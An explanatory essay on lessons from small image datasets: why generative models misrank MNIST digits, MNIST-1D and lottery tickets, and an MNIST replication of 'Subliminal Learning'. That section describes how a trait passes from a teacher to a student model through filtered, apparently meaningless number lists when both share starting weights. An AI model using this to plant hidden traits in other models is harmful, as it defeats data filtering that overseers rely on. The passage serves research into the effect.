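A classifier trained on clothing will put a handwritten 7 into some category of clothing, because those categories are its only possible outputs. One idea for detecting unfamiliar inputs is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each possible image is, and to reject any image with a low probability.

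For *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Jie Ren and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST. The model predicts each pixel's grey level from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities together to get the probability of the whole image. It gave MNIST digits a higher probability than pictures of clothing, although it had never trained on a digit. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues had reported the same result in 2018.

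*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) measures how wrong the ranking is by reporting the chance that a randomly chosen clothing image looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen digit. Guessing would give 50%, and the raw probabilities gave 8.9%. A system that rejected the least probable images would mostly reject clothes and accept digits.

Ren and colleagues measured how much each pixel contributed to the probability a model assigned to an image, and found that the background dominated the total. Blank pixels are easy to predict, and a digit has more of them than most clothes do. As an invented example, suppose a model trained on clothing assigns 0.1 bits to a blank pixel, 4 to a garment pixel and 7 to a pen-stroke pixel, where more bits mean a lower probability. Stroke pixels get the most bits because the training images contained no pen strokes.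 A shirt with 400 garment pixels and 384 blank ones totals about 1,640 bits, while a digit with 150 stroke pixels and 634 blank ones totals about 1,110. The model therefore assigns the digit a higher probability than the shirt, even though it assigns each stroke pixel a lower probability than a garment pixel.

Ren and colleagues' remedy uses a second model, trained on copies of the images with randomly altered pixels, which learns mostly what backgrounds look like. Dividing the first model's probability by the second's largely cancels the effect of the background, so the ratio depends mostly on the object. They reported that the ratio ranked clothing above digits 99.4% of the time. The paper on the multiscale method reports that running their published code did not reproduce this figure, and that the multiscale method reached 82.6% without tuning.

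The warning about raw probabilities has held up for colour photographs too. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. The house-number photographs lack MNIST's blank background, but they are smoother than CIFAR-10's and so easier to predict. The explanation based on blank backgrounds therefore applies only to the clothes and digits, but in both pairs of datasets, models can give simple images high probabilities whatever the images show.

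### The fruit fly of deep learning

Defenders of small datasets argue that such mistakes are a reason to design small experiments better, since large ones are slow and costly. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, compares MNIST to the fruit fly. Geneticists worked out much of their science on peas, moulds, flies and mice, which breed quickly and cost little, and later used yeast and fly genomes to help interpret the human one. Similarly, a researcher can train a good MNIST classifier in under a minute and try many ideas in a day. Greydanus wants large experiments too, but thinks a field needs small ones to understand the results of large ones.

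The optimizer Adam became standard after early tests on small images. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014 with experiments that included simple classifiers and multilayer perceptrons on MNIST. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still change at a useful rate. A later variant, AdamW, is the baseline against which Muon is compared in training language models.

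Greydanus also lists dropout, convolutional networks and two kinds of generative model as ideas that began on MNIST. But convolutional networks are older than MNIST, and LeCun was testing them on other digits in 1989. The argument's larger weakness is that it lists only successes, and nobody has counted the ideas that worked on MNIST but nowhere else.

Greydanus thinks MNIST itself is a poor fruit fly, because it hardly separates different kinds of model, is larger than it needs to be and cannot be adjusted. His replacement is MNIST-1D, which he later published in a revised version with Dmitry Kobak. Each example is a wiggly line of 40 numbers instead of a picture. A short program makes the examples as follows:

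1. It starts from one of ten hand-made patterns of 12 points, each of which resembles a digit when drawn as a line.
2. It adds 36 to 60 extra points around the pattern and moves the pattern to a random position.
3. It changes the pattern's size, adds smooth random noise and tilts the whole line.
4. It reduces the result to 40 points.

The standard version has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Its training set contains 160,000 numbers, compared with about 47 million in MNIST's. A researcher can change the noise, the shifts or the length in the settings.

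Greydanus trained common models on MNIST-1D and on a version in which he put the 40 points of every example into the same scrambled order. The recurrent network among them processes the points one after another.

| Model | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (logistic regression) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Multilayer perceptron | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Recurrent network | over 99% | 91% | 57% |
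| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Human expert | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

On MNIST, the last three kinds of network are nearly level, because the centred digits hide most of the convolutional network's advantage. On MNIST-1D, the convolutional network leads the perceptron by 26 percentage points, because it can find the pattern anywhere along the line. The shuffled version confirms this explanation. Shuffling removes the information about which points are neighbours, and the convolutional network loses 38 percentage points while the perceptron loses none.

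Greydanus then used the dataset to study winning tickets, in about two days of work. He pruned 92% of a network's weights, and the ticket that remained still beat the full network when he reversed every line from end to end, which keeps neighbouring points together. Its performance fell much more when he shuffled the points. It also kept its lead after he gave it new random starting weights, contrary to what Frankle and Carbin had found on MNIST. The surviving weights in the first layer were next to each other far more often than chance would predict. Pruning had apparently produced something like the local connections that LeCun had built into his networks by hand.

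His experiment gives a plausible reason why tickets work and a clear prediction that others can test on photographs. It doesn't show that starting weights never matter, since the result may depend on how sparse the network is. Frankle and Carbin had also found on CIFAR-10 that pruned networks could do well with new random weights if the pruning was moderate, but not if it was heavy.

### Learning digits from noise

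MNIST can also help isolate the cause of an effect researchers first noticed in much larger models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists with an obvious connection to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the trait too. It was hard to rule out hidden references to the trait in the numbers that a language model could detect.

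An experiment with MNIST removed that doubt. The researchers built a small multilayer perceptron with the usual ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that stood for nothing. It worked like this:

1. They made two copies of the network with the same random starting weights, a teacher and a student.
2. They trained the teacher on MNIST's digits in the normal way, using only its ten digit outputs.
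3. They fed images of random noise to the teacher and recorded its three extra outputs.
4. They trained the student to produce the same three numbers for the same noise.

The student network never trained on a digit or a label, yet it correctly classified more than half of MNIST's test digits, compared with a tenth for random guessing. The effect disappeared when the student started from different random weights than the teacher.

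The shared starting weights explain how this can happen. Learning the digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which also feed the three extra outputs. To match those outputs, the student had to change its own hidden layers, and because the two networks began as copies, it changed them in a similar direction. Its ten digit outputs could then use the new hidden layers, even though their own weights were still at their starting values. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the networks have the same starting weights and the training steps are small enough, imitating the teacher on any inputs cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned.

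The condition also held for language models. Traits passed between models built on the same original model, but usually not between models built on different ones. The MNIST student's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly a trait will pass between language models. The experiment does show that the numbers need no hidden meaning for a trait to pass, and that the condition to check is whether the two models share a starting point.

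### When a result from small images carries over

A failure on small images is usually better evidence than a success. A single pair of datasets where generative models give high probabilities to unfamiliar images is enough to disprove the claim that they give such images low probabilities. Elastic weight consolidation failed on five pairs of digits in 2018, and in 2026 it still lost nearly everything except the latest classes on CIFAR-100. A method that fails on easy images will rarely do better on harder ones, but it can happen, as with vision transformers, which did badly until they had enough images.

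A positive result is more convincing if someone has checked whether a trivial method can match it. Turning every pixel black or white takes one line of code, and it would have shown in 2017 that the resistance of Mądry's MNIST network to adversarial attacks owed much to the digits themselves. Random pruning served as a control in the work on winning tickets, as did scrambling the points for MNIST-1D. Each of these controls removes or exploits one property of the data, so the change in the score shows how much that property contributed.

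It also helps to know what condition a finding depends on and to be able to measure that condition in other networks. Frankle and Carbin at first had no way to predict which larger networks would contain winning tickets. Researchers later found that they could do so by mixing the weights of two trained copies of a network, a test that correctly separated the earlier successes from the failures. The effect in *Subliminal Learning* depends on shared starting weights, which researchers could check in models with billions of weights.

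Designs and settings tuned on a small dataset deserve less trust. Greydanus used a program to search for the best activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output, for a network trained on MNIST-1D. The function it found clearly beat the standard ones on that dataset. In convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it lowered the training loss quickly at first, which the search had rewarded, but its final results were only average.
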